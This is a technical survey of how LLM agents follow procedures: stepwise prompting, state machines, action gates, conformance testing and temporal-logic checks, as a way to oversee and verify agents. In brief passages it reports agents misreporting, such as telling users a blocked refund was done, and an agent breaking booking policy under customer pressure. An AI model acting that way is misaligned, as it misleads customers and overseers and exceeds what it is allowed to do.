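A fault in SOP-Bench shows that higher accuracy can come with lower conformance to the procedure. In the warehouse inspection domain, the barcode tool contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that always trusted the tool could get at most 58.7 percent right. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57 percent with the whole procedure in one prompt because it read the barcode result from the task's input data. It scored 45 percent with one step at a time because it used the tool, as the procedure required. Schabert and Peters left this domain out of their main results.

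### Small gains and losses on average

The following table gives the results for 12 domains, in percent. It omits video annotation, where the procedure has too many branches for the coverage measure to work.

| Model | Adherence: whole | Adherence: stepwise | Grounded success: whole | Grounded success: stepwise | Change in ordinary success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76 | 95 | 61.0 | 67.5 | +2.3 |
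| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 | 97 | 78.6 | 79.0 | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92 | 99 | 84.8 | 82.0 | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95 | 99 | 85.5 | 83.8 | −3.8 |

With separate steps, Ministral's grounded success rose by 6.5 points. Its ordinary success rose by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance, because correct answers reached without following the procedure fell by 4.2 points. All three larger models got significantly fewer answers right with separate steps. Their grounded success hardly changed, except for a small but significant drop for GLM 5.

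The average for Ministral also depends heavily on one domain. In traffic spoofing, a fraud detection procedure, the model's grounded success rose from 6 to 64 percent. With every domain weighted equally, Ministral gained about 6 points, but only a little over 1 point if traffic spoofing is excluded. Excluding it also turns the average for all four models from a gain of 1.5 points into a loss of 2 points. Stepwise delivery clearly helped with a procedure that the models had mostly not followed, but there is little sign that it improved accuracy in general.

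The models were somewhat more predictable when they received one step at a time. Path consistency rose significantly, from 65 to 78 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 70 to 77 percent for GLM 5. On a procedure for classifying dangerous goods, for example, GLM 5 used six different sequences of tools with the whole prompt and only one with separate steps. The gains for Kimi K2.5 and Ministral were smaller and could be due to chance, and Ministral used more distinct sequences with separate steps.

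### Procedures with branches

The largest losses were in procedures with decision trees. Grounded success fell by an average of 21.6 points in video classification and 14.0 points in the harder version of referral abuse detection. Ministral, the small model, also dropped from 60 to 44 percent in video classification and from 60 to 38 percent in the referral procedure.

Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to the model's inability to look ahead. Suppose the refund agent finds at step 2 that the customer's details don't match. If its prompt contains the whole procedure, the instruction to transfer the customer to staff is already there. If the prompt contains only step 2, it may not mention transfers, and when the model reports the failed check, a server that sends the steps in a fixed order will still send the instruction to ask for a reason.

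A related problem appeared in pilot runs of a customer service procedure, whose last two steps covered the conditions for escalating a case and then the conditions for treating it as resolved. When the model received one step at a time, it chose escalation before considering whether the case was resolved. An LLM found the fault by reading the record of completed steps and reversed the order, which reduced the loss from 14 points to 4. The detailed record helped correct the mistake, but separating the steps had made the mistake more damaging because the model couldn't compare the two sets of conditions.

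These losses don't seem inevitable when the model gets one step at a time. JourneyBench's procedures also have branches, and GPT-4o did equally well with both kinds of delivery when everything worked. The difference is that in JourneyBench, code read the tool results and chose the next step. A fixed list of steps suits a checklist, but a procedure with branches needs a transition function somewhere. If the server doesn't have one, the model has to choose a branch without seeing where each one leads.

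### What changed along with the delivery

Giving the model one step at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as giving it the whole procedure in one prompt, and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long. With Kimi K2.5, the average run went from 2.1 to 4.4 cents and from 37 to 81 seconds. StateFlow had cut costs by replacing a long prompt with short ones, but here every step added a call to the model, and every call included the conversation so far. Schabert and Peters didn't use prompt caching, which makes repeated text cheaper, so a company could probably reduce the extra cost by using it.

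The experiment also changed several things at once. With separate steps, the model received shorter instructions, couldn't see later steps and got extra advice at each step, such as treating an empty tool result as a success. Any of these could have affected the results. The corrections to the procedures may also have favoured stepwise delivery, because Schabert and Peters found the faults in records of stepwise runs and didn't do an equivalent search with the whole prompt.

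Their finding that adherence improved for every model depends on how many of the expected tools a run must use. It holds if the requirement is 30, 50 or 70 percent. But if a run must use all of them, adherence falls from 87 to 84 percent for GLM 5 and from 89 to 83 percent for Kimi K2.5. Separate steps made these models less likely to ignore most of a procedure, but may also have made them more likely to leave out a single tool.

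It's hard to tell whether this reversal is real. SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools that each task requires, so in two branching domains Schabert and Peters inferred them from successful runs with the whole prompt. This favours the whole prompt under a strict test. Inferring the tools from successful stepwise runs instead favoured the stepwise approach. The improvement for Ministral held under every definition they tried.

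### Why weaker models gained in two experiments and lost in another

Yu and colleagues ran a cleaner test in July 2026, as part of a larger experiment on SOPBench. They kept the whole procedure visible and only pointed the model to the current step. They divided their rewritten rules into short functions, one for each customer request and one for each check. A program kept track of the current function, but the model had to update it by calling a bookkeeping tool, for example to begin a check or report its result. The harness recorded deviations without blocking them.

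These are the success rates on the 125 banking tasks, in percent.

| Model | Official rules, whole | Rewritten rules, whole | Rewritten rules, one function at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6 | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2 | 86.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 68.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 75.2 | 48.8 |

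The two strongest models gained 3 to 6 points from receiving one function at a time, and the two weakest lost 14 to 26. The gains on banking alone are small enough to be uncertain, but they persisted across all seven of SOPBench's domains. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 58 tasks only when it received one function at a time and 19 only when it received the whole text. For Qwen2.5-7B, which was tested on only six of the domains, the numbers were 59 and 237.

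DeepSeek improved almost entirely by refusing more of the requests that it should refuse. Over the seven domains, its success rate was 88.2 percent with the whole text and 92.9 percent with one function at a time. When the prompt showed the current function first and the whole text below it, the rate was 91.0 percent. More than half of the gain therefore came without hiding any of the text, though both differences are only just significant. A designer who worries about losing look-ahead could keep the whole procedure in the prompt and still get much of the benefit.

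GPT-4o-mini's results are harder to reconcile with the other experiments. When it was given one step at a time, its average score on JourneyBench rose from 0.437 to 0.649, but its success rate in Yu and colleagues' system fell from 75.2 to 48.8 percent. The benchmarks differ in many ways, but the most relevant difference is probably what happens after a step is finished. JourneyBench's harness advances to the next step automatically and removes the previous step's tools. In Yu and colleagues' system, the model has to declare the step finished and can keep calling any tool.

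GPT-4o-mini often kept running checks after it had already done what the customer wanted. In 19 of its 64 failed runs, the final result was right and the agent broke no rules, but the sequence of calls was wrong. Counting those runs as successes would raise its score to 64.0 percent and remove more than half of the loss.

The bookkeeping alone doesn't explain the rest. The weaker models' scores didn't change significantly when they had to use the same bookkeeping tool but could see the whole text. Yu and colleagues asked four models, including the two weakest, about their position in the procedure, and all four scored at least 0.91 out of 1. The weaker models could therefore identify the current step but often failed to act on it. Agents in τ²-bench also showed a mismatch between reported position and action, sometimes making the right moves while reporting the wrong stage.

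Ministral's results fit this pattern reasonably well. It was also a small model, but it only had to report each step as finished, and the server then supplied the next one. A weak model may get little help from a state machine that it has to operate itself, so a shop that wants to run its refund agent on a cheap model should probably let code make the transitions.

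## Showing the state, giving an instruction, or blocking the action

A program that tracks an agent's place in a procedure can show the agent the current state, tell it what to do next, or block actions that the state rules out. Delivering a procedure one step at a time usually changes several of these at once, so it's hard to tell which one matters. A study from September 2026 separated them by giving the same models the same tasks and varying only how strongly the program used the stored state to steer the agent.

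### A state machine for a list of jobs

Each task was an office project, such as buying equipment, with 5 to 18 steps. The system prompt, called the brief, listed the steps and their prerequisites. For example, the agent could sign the service agreement only after setting up a budget code. A scripted user then sent 44 messages, some of which asked for steps out of order. Halfway through, the user cancelled one step and dropped a prerequisite of another.

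A program recorded each step as to do, done or cancelled. A step still to do counts as blocked if any of its prerequisites isn't done. The right response to a request depends on the step's status.

| Status of the requested step | Correct response |
|---|---|
| to do, all prerequisites done | carry it out |
| to do, but blocked | explain what is missing |
| done | confirm that it is done |
| done, and the user explicitly orders a repeat | carry it out again |
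| cancelled | decline |

The state of the project is the combination of all these values, so ten steps can give up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, states. The five rules above generate the transition table, which would be too large to write out by hand.

The agent's own model compiled the machine for each project. It read the brief and returned every step's prerequisites as JSON, then did the same for the change of plan. The program used the result without correcting errors. On each request, another call to the same model, the matcher, identified which step the user meant and whether the user had ordered a repeat.

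The agent carried out each step by writing a receipt, a line containing the step's completion code and a work order number that was new for each request. The code proved that the agent had picked the right step, and the number proved that it had done the work for this request instead of copying an old receipt. Only a receipt could mark a step as done, so the stored state didn't change if the agent merely claimed to have finished. The researchers deliberately corrupted the state in some runs, and calculated that rebuilding it from the receipts would have restored the right decision at 409 of the 417 affected points.

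### Four conditions

The researchers compared four ways of using this state:

- **Transcript:** the agent has only the brief and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** the program adds an accurate list of every step's status to each user message.
- **Instruction:** the program adds one instruction about the requested step, such as not to repeat it because it is done.
- **Gate:** the program adds the same instruction and also refuses any receipt that violates the stored state.

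Each project included two requests for blocked steps, two new requests for finished steps, a question about the cancelled step, and one genuine order to repeat something. A run succeeded only if the agent took every required action the correct number of times and did nothing else.

In one published run, the agent had finished step s10 and written the receipt RC-4808/#W1941. At message 20, the user asked for the same step with a new work order number, #W7375, but didn't order a repeat. The agent should have pointed to the old receipt. It booked the step again when it had only the transcript, and also when it had the checklist, which marked s10 as done. With the instruction, it confirmed the earlier work and booked nothing. It did the same in the gate condition, where the gate had nothing to refuse because the agent had already followed the instruction.

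These are the success rates, in percent, over 128 projects per cell. The 15-step projects also had more prerequisites per step.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | Qwen3-235B, 15 steps | Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps | Qwen3.6-35B, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38 | 50 | 80 | 63 | 25 | 32 |
| Checklist | 55 | 59 | 80 | 88 | 32 | 36 |
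| Instruction | 84 | 87 | 88 | 95 | 68 | 75 |
| Gate | 98 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 97 |

Without reasoning, the instruction and the gate each clearly improved the results, but the checklist was significantly better than the transcript only for the larger model at ten steps. In a second set of projects, about software releases, the checklist didn't help. The rates there were 48 percent with the transcript, 44 with the checklist, 78 with the instruction and 93 with the gate.

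Reasoning narrowed the gaps mainly by improving the weakest condition. At ten steps, the transcript-only condition rose from 38 to 80 percent, and no difference between neighbouring conditions was significant. Reasoning didn't improve results with the gate. Most of the remaining failures there were steps the agent should have taken but didn't, and a gate can't force an agent to act.

Scores achieved with the gate are weak evidence of how good the model is, because a simple script that tried to carry out every request scored 99 percent with the same gate. This helps a company that wants to use a cheap model, but it also means that the results depend almost entirely on the stored state.

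In runs with an earlier version of the brief, the gate used no more tokens than the transcript alone, even counting the matcher's calls, because the agent's replies were shorter. The checklist used 34 to 58 percent more.

### Refusals that cite a code

Some of these gaps depend on how the researchers scored refusals. An agent might say that a step is cancelled and that it will take no action, but then cite the step's code and the new work order number. The main scoring counted such a reply as carrying out the step. A second scoring counted it as a refusal, which changed the results considerably for Qwen3-235B at ten steps without reasoning.

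| Condition | Main scoring (%) | Second scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38 | 50 |
| Checklist | 55 | 79 |
| Ledger written by the agent | 70 | 81 |
| Instruction | 84 | 90 |
| Gate | 98 | 98 |

In the extra condition, the agent kept its own ledger of completed steps, which nobody checked. Agents with the ledger scored 15 points higher on the main scoring than agents with the accurate checklist, and the researchers suggest that writing down a status influences a model more strongly than reading one. But the gap shrinks to 2 points on the second scoring, so most of it seems to come from agents that refused correctly and cited a code. The ledger also didn't reliably prevent repeats. In 44 of the 46 repeats that the researchers examined, the agent had already marked the step as done.

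On the second scoring, the instruction's lead over the checklist is also no longer significant at ten steps, nor is the gate's lead over the instruction. A version with real tools avoids the problem, because mentioning a code in a sentence can't trigger a tool call. Over 50 ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 34 percent with the transcript, 62 percent with the checklist, 96 percent with the instruction and 98 percent with the gate. The instruction's large advantage over the checklist therefore seems real. The gate refused no calls and added almost nothing for this model.

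Qwen3.6-35B scored 88 percent with both the instruction and the gate. When the user asked for a blocked step, it sometimes carried out the prerequisites without being asked and then the step itself. The gate allowed each call because the state permitted it at that moment. A stricter gate, which also blocked any step the user hadn't requested, raised the score to 96 percent, although with 50 projects that difference could be due to chance.

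### The fresh-order hazard

When the agents had only the transcript, their most common mistake was repeating a finished step. The researchers call this the fresh-order hazard. The agent treats a new request as a new order, confirms that the prerequisites are complete, and goes ahead without checking whether the work is still needed. A refund agent that did this could pay twice if a customer repeated the request.

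To find out what the agents relied on, the researchers took 248 points at which the user had asked Qwen3-235B for a step that was already finished. They kept the earlier conversation fixed, changed one thing at a time and sampled eight replies. The model repeated the step in 21 percent of replies with the original conversation, 10 percent with the checklist added and 1 percent with the instruction. Rewriting the agent's old receipt as ordinary prose raised the rate to 36 percent, and deleting it raised the rate to 79 percent.

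The model evidently judged whether a step was finished largely from its own receipts. Results from two memory systems support this. One searched the conversation and copied similar exchanges, including their receipts, into the prompt, which raised success from 38 to 67 percent at ten steps. The other restated past events in prose and reached only 43 percent, which was not a clear improvement. A harness that summarises long conversations should therefore probably keep receipts word for word.

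The wording of the brief also made a large difference. All the success rates above come from a brief stating that each step is performed once. Under the original brief, which left this out, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning completed 16 of 32 projects from the transcript alone. Adding the sentence raised that to all 32, and raised the number completed without reasoning from 4 to 11. The sentence helped Qwen3-235B less, raising its success rate without reasoning from 30 to 38 percent at ten steps.

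An agent that repeated a step did not clearly disobey the original brief, because a careful reader could take a new request as a new order. One sentence fixed the problem for DeepSeek with reasoning, without any stored state, though 32 projects is a small sample.

### Obedience, stored state and matching

Neither the checklist nor the instruction works if the agent ignores it. When instructed not to act, Qwen3.6-35B complied 85 percent of the time, Qwen3-235B 95 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 100 percent. Moving the same instruction from the user's message to the system prompt lowered Qwen3-235B's success at ten steps from 84 to 39 percent.

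The gate works whether or not the agent follows instructions, but it relies on the stored state being correct. Across ten sets of runs with Qwen3-235B, the agent missed 68 steps with the gate in place. In 35 of these cases, the compiled machine had wrongly marked the step as blocked, for example because it still listed a cancelled step as a prerequisite. The models extracted the original prerequisites almost perfectly but made more mistakes extracting the change of plan. Qwen3.6-35B got the dropped prerequisite right in only 68 percent of projects.

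These mistakes had little effect overall. With a perfect machine, Qwen3-235B would have completed at most two more of the 128 projects. But success with the gate drops quickly as errors accumulate. In a test that deliberately corrupted the state, success fell from 98 percent to 72 percent with an average of about 0.8 errors per project, to 41 percent with about 1.9, and to 6 percent with about 6.5. The worst error was wrongly marking a step as done. All 12 projects in which this was the only error failed.

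After a refusal, the agent can also mislead the user. In the basic version, the agent learned about a refusal only at the next message, so its visible reply could still report the work as complete. Qwen3.6-35B did this in 70 of 86 refusals. When the program reported the refusal at once and let the agent rewrite its reply, it did this in none of 89, and the success rate stayed the same. A shop would want the second version, because in the first the agent could tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the gate has blocked it.

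The matcher is probably the weakest part. In the main experiments, it assigned requests built from templates to the right step almost every time. When another model reworded the requests, the matcher's accuracy dropped to about 97.6 percent. Each project has 19 such requests, so if errors were independent, only 0.976¹⁹ ≈ 63 percent of projects would have no mismatch. Over 64 projects, Qwen3-235B's success rate fell from 92 to 58 percent with the instruction and from 100 to 78 percent with the gate. Its success rate didn't change significantly in the transcript and checklist conditions.

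Nearly all the mismatches came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which replaced "place the main equipment order". The matcher assigned it to a different equipment step, and the program reported to the agent that the step was done or blocked. The agent followed the instruction and never placed the order. The same model understood the phrase correctly when it had only the transcript, but the program's confident instruction overrode that interpretation and gave the agent no reason to doubt the match.

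The gate also can't determine which step the user wants when several are permitted. In 111 requests that could refer to either of two available steps, the agent should have asked which one the user meant. Instead, it booked one of them 32 times with the gate and 31 times with the transcript alone. The tests had only one scripted, cooperative user, and no tools failed, so real customers would probably expose more of these problems.

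### When a gate helps

A gate helps when an agent often attempts actions that can be identified as wrong from the stored data. It has little effect when such attempts are rare, and it does harm when its decisions are less accurate than the agent's. In the refund agent, a gate suits the identity check but not the decision about whether a customer's reason is valid.

The airline tasks in τ²-bench fit the first case for some models. Kang and colleagues explain that each task requires the agent either to refuse a request or to make the right change. The September study compiled the airline's policy into 16 rules for the tools that change bookings. It compared four conditions over 100 conversations each, with Qwen3-235B as both the agent and the customer.

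| Condition | Success (%) | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 39 | 26 |
| Booking status and rules shown | 52 | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49 | 8 |
| Gate | 54 | 0 |

The gate's gain of 15 points has a confidence interval of 4 to 26 points. The success rates of the three kinds of help are too close to rank, but only the gate stopped every violation. With the warning, the agent sometimes gave in to pressure. In one conversation, it cancelled an ineligible booking as a "goodwill gesture" because the customer said a colleague had promised the cancellation.

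The same gate barely changed Qwen3.6-35B's success rate, which went from 73.0 to 75.5 percent. The rules could have caught a violation in only 7 of its 200 ordinary conversations, compared with 24 of 100 for the larger model. Eligibility rules can't detect the smaller model's usual mistakes, such as choosing the wrong flight or payment method.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, got similar results on the airline tasks with four hand-written gates. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and it rose by almost the same amount when they repeated the test with new random seeds. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but they didn't repeat that test. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, gates brought no improvement.

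Nearly all of the gain for GPT-4o-mini came from one gate, which checked whether a booking could be cancelled and was right all 161 times it refused. The baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. Even a correct refusal didn't guarantee success, and on one task the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

The quality of compiled rules can vary between attempts. The September study's 16 rules blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's answer key. When a model compiled the same policy again, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49, because those for basic economy tickets were too strict.

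Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, looked for such faults systematically. In one case, an instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups needed for authentication, so no conversation could get past it. Simple checks that didn't use a model repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidate rules for the airline. With the remaining rules in force, the share of booking changes that violated the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent, though the number of changes also fell from 353 to 116. The starting figure drops to 36.8 percent if the policy is read as letting a customer confirm several changes at once.

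### When the gate has to judge the moment

*PM-Bench* is a case where a gate can do harm. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, simulate a week of 80 steps in which an agent has to carry out 81 planned actions at the right time, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear in the story, while others are visible only if the agent checks the clock or another source, such as email. If TP is the number of due actions that the agent chose, FP the number it chose wrongly and FN the number it missed, the score is

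Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

GPT-5.4 scored 72.5 percent on its own and 79.1 percent when it could set itself regular reminders to check for changes. The September study tested its own conditions on the same week. The table shows average Set-F1 over four runs, in percent.

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 67 | 63 |
| Ledger written by the agent | 71 | 66 |
| Checklist | 77 | 72 |
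| Instruction | 71 | 72 |
| Gate based on the matcher's judgement | 70 | 55 |
| Gate based only on stored state | 72 | 66 |

The checklist did best or tied for best here because it showed the condition each planned action was waiting for. Qwen3-235B's false alarms fell from 7.8 to 1.0 per run. But the checklist didn't make the agent look for hidden cues, and the agent still missed all 15 actions that depended on a source other than the clock. With instructions, the agent checked the clock and other sources twice as often and missed fewer actions, but 28 percent of the matcher's announcements were wrong and the agent usually followed them.

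The worst result came from a gate that refused any action the matcher hadn't recognised as due. For Qwen3.6-35B, the matcher recognised only 37 percent of the due actions. The gate refused an average of 21.5 choices per run, and 16.8 of those choices were correct. A gate that refused only finished or cancelled actions avoided most of this damage, but it had little to block because the benchmark already removes finished actions from the menu. All the runs used the same simulated week, so small differences between conditions may not hold for another week.

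A model's judgement about timing can still help if the system uses it differently. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each pending intention with the messages that support it. At every step, the model judges whether to act on an intention, wait or look for more information. The system can then add an action that the agent overlooked or block one that the evidence contradicts, but it cannot block an action merely because no stored intention matches it.

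On PM-Bench, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's Set-F1 from 52 to 76 percent, cut its miss rate from 57 to 25 percent, and cut its false-alarm rate from 22.5 to 10 percent. The comparison with the September study isn't exact because the models and other details differ, but a matcher that misses a cue does less damage when the agent can still act on its own reading.

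## Testing whether an agent follows its machine

A gate can stop some wrong actions, but the shop still needs to know how often its agent makes other mistakes. With a written machine, the shop can derive test conversations from the transition table and compare traces of real conversations with the table.

### Scripts for the refund agent

A test script is a sequence of inputs with the output that the table prescribes after each one. For example, if the inputs are *order found* and *identity failed*, the agent should ask for the email and postcode and then transfer the customer. Three common measures describe how much of the machine a set of scripts covers:

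- State coverage is the share of states that the scripts visit.
- Transition coverage is the share of transitions that they take.
- Path coverage is the share of complete routes from the initial state to a final state.

Two scripts are enough to visit all five of the refund agent's states. In one, the conversation goes through VERIFY and DECIDE to PAID, and in the other, the customer immediately asks for a person. Covering all nine transitions takes six scripts, because six of the transitions end the conversation and each script can include only one of them. The same scripts can cover the other three transitions. Covering every path is impossible because there is no limit to how many times a customer can mistype the order number. If the scripts allow at most r mistyped numbers, there are 6(r + 1) paths, which is 12 for r = 1 and 18 for r = 2.

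None of these scripts covers the 15 blank cells. One such cell, (START, within policy), comes up whenever a customer opens with "my kettle arrived cracked" instead of an order number. The shop has to decide what should happen in each blank cell before anyone can test it. If they all lead to HUMAN, each needs its own script and the total rises to 21. If the agent should answer and stay in the same state, the existing six scripts could cover all 15. Separate scripts are still better, because an early mistake can hide everything after it, as it did in the tutoring experiment.

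### Checking the next state as well as the output

Suppose the agent pays a refund correctly but then stays in DECIDE instead of moving to PAID. A test script that ends with the refund would still pass, even though the agent would pay again if the customer gave a second reason. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) calls this a transfer error. Full transition coverage catches every wrong output but can miss a wrong next state.

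The W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed independently in the 1970s, solves this by adding inputs that reveal which state the machine has reached. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, write the set of tests as

T = C · Σ^{≤k+1} · W

For each state, C contains an input sequence that leads to it. Σ^{≤k+1} contains every sequence of at most k + 1 further inputs, where k is the number of states the tested system may have beyond those in the specification. For every pair of states, W, the characterisation set, contains an input sequence that produces different outputs from the two. The dots mean that each test joins one sequence from each set.

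The method needs a complete table, so suppose the refund agent gives a general answer in every blank cell and stays where it is. It also needs a machine without duplicate states, so PAID and HUMAN merge into END, where the agent no longer replies. One sequence of two inputs then identifies the state:

| State | Reply to *order found* | Reply to *identity confirmed* after that |
|---|---|---|
| START | ask for email and postcode | ask for the reason |
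| VERIFY | general answer | ask for the reason |
| DECIDE | general answer | general answer |
| END | none | none |

With k = 0, this gives 32 scripts. Each script tests one of the eight inputs in one of the four states, then ends with the two identifying inputs. An agent that stayed in DECIDE after paying would reply to those two inputs and fail. If a deterministic agent has at most four states and passes all 32 scripts, it follows the table in every possible conversation. Allowing for one extra state raises the number of scripts to about 256, and allowing for two raises it to about 2,000.

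Chow tried the method by hand on real designs. A process controller with five states and four inputs needed 48 tests, which found an error that transition coverage could have missed. About 400 tests of a graphics command language found eight errors, but transition coverage would have found them too.

### What an LLM changes

The guarantee depends on assumptions that an LLM agent breaks. One is that the state and the input determine the reply, so that a single run settles each test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that the scores of six coding agent configurations, each run ten times, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of words. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to nondeterministic machines, but their tests compare every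 response the two machines can give to an input sequence, and one run of an LLM agent shows only one of its possible replies.

The number of hidden states is another problem. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that no finite set of tests is enough without some assumption about the system, because it could behave correctly for the length of the longest test and go wrong on the next input. Testers therefore assume a maximum number of states, but each extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. Vaandrager and Melse prove that some methods, including the W-method, also work under the weaker assumption that every state can be reached by a sequence in C followed by at most k inputs. This allows many more hidden states, but an LLM's behaviour can depend on its whole context. Short scripts won't find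 a mistake that appears only after 40 messages or after the harness has summarised the conversation.

The tester also has to recognise the agent's outputs, which is easy for a refund call but harder for a sentence that may or may not promise a refund. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, used an LLM to judge conversations with four customer service agents. Their system mapped each agent's activities through chat alone, replayed the conversation up to a chosen point and then tried to get past a check, for example by saying yes before the agent had asked for confirmation. It tested 39 to 46 different checks per agent on average, with false-alarm rates of 3 to 7 percent. When real failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as happens if an agent fails 1 percent of runs and a judge wrongly fails 5 percent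 of the good ones.

Inputs vary as well, because each column of the table stands for many possible messages. An agent can handle "MORE" and reject "more", so a script should use several wordings of each input.

### What a clean set of runs proves

Because replies vary, the shop has to repeat each script. If the agent fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

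p = 1 − 0.05^{1/N}

| Runs, all without failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger numbers of runs, 3/N is a good approximation. DeepSeek's perfect scores in the tutoring experiment came from 20 runs per prompt, so its true failure rate with any one of those prompts could be almost 14 percent. Combining the 60 runs lowers the limit to about 5 percent, but only for the average failure rate across the three prompts.

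Running each of the shop's 21 scripts 60 times would take 1,260 conversations and still not rule out a 4 percent failure rate on any particular script. Rarer failures are even easier to miss. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts has a 73 percent chance of completing a 313-prompt safety test without giving one.

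*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same limit for false alarms in AI-text detection and adds that testers must fix the number of runs in advance. A tester who keeps adding runs until the results look good needs a different calculation. The limit also applies only to conversations like the ones in the test, so 60 clean runs with a polite customer prove little about how the agent will behave with an angry one.

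Detecting that an agent has become worse after an update takes more runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points requires about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 10 percent risk of missing the drop. This is about right if the shop already knows that the old version succeeded 90 percent of the time. If it has to measure that too, it needs a little over 200 runs of each version. The paper recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few runs to decide, and a sequential test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the paper's experiments, the sequential test reduced the number of runs by 78 percent.

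### Five ways to score the same traces

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund and would pass the identity check. The agent should call find_order, check_identity, check_policy and issue_refund, in that order. The table shows how five possible runs are scored.

| What the agent does | Final result | Required tools, any order | Exact sequence | Up to first violation | No refund before identity check |
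|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows the procedure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | kept |
| skips the identity check | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | broken |
| checks identity after paying | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | broken |
| looks up the order twice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | kept |
| makes all three checks, then transfers the customer | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | kept |

A score for the final result doesn't measure how the agent reached it, so a company that uses only this score would never notice the skipped identity check. Counting the tools the agent used, regardless of order, as Schabert and Peters did, detects a missing identity check but not one made too late.

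JourneyBench's exact sequence check catches both faults but gives the harmless second lookup the same score as the faults. Scoring up to the first violation, as Jin did for the tutor, penalizes the second lookup as much as a missing identity check because both happen at the same point. The last column separates the dangerous runs from the others but doesn't show that the customer who should have been paid wasn't.

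### Writing rules about time

Crouse and colleagues used linear temporal logic to keep an agent's steps in order. The same logic can express the rule in the last column. A first attempt is

¬refund U confirmed

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". This is too strict, because *until* requires the identity to be confirmed eventually. A customer who fails the check and goes to a member of staff would break the rule, even though nobody paid anything. The correct version allows for conversations without a refund:

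(¬refund U confirmed) ∨ G ¬refund

Here ∨ means "or" and G means "at every step". The formula has to hold separately for each order number, because otherwise a customer could confirm their identity for one order and get a refund for another.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, present a language for such rules. Each step of a trace records the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position, and a program checks the rules without asking another model for its opinion. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

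1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

The program can check a finished trace or examine each tool call before it runs. A premature refund breaks the rule immediately, so the program can block it. A rule such as "every approved refund is eventually paid" can't be broken until the conversation ends, so the program has to check it afterwards.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of procedure, with loops, branches and 2 to 50 required tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like tool_a, so the models couldn't guess a procedure from the names. In the "warning" condition, the program blocked a call that broke a rule but let the agent repeat it. In the "stopping" condition, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The results are from July 2026.

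| Model | Correct answers (%) | Rules on overall order kept (%) | Compliance | With warning | With stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9 | 62.2 | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3 | 68.6 | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.8 | 45.0 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.8 | 29.2 | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4 | 15.3 | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
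| Gemma 4 26B | 32.5 | 11.1 | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.6 | 11.9 | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro got 94.4 percent of answers right while following only 15.3 percent of the rules on overall order. Qwen3-Next-80B complied much better but gave fewer than half as many correct answers. Whether a model answers correctly is therefore a poor guide to whether it followed the procedure, and vice versa.

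Some of the ordering violations may be harmless. Elkoussy and Perez derived the rules for each task from a single correct trace and report that models sometimes made several calls at once instead of one after another. If the calls didn't depend on each other, a human supervisor might not care.

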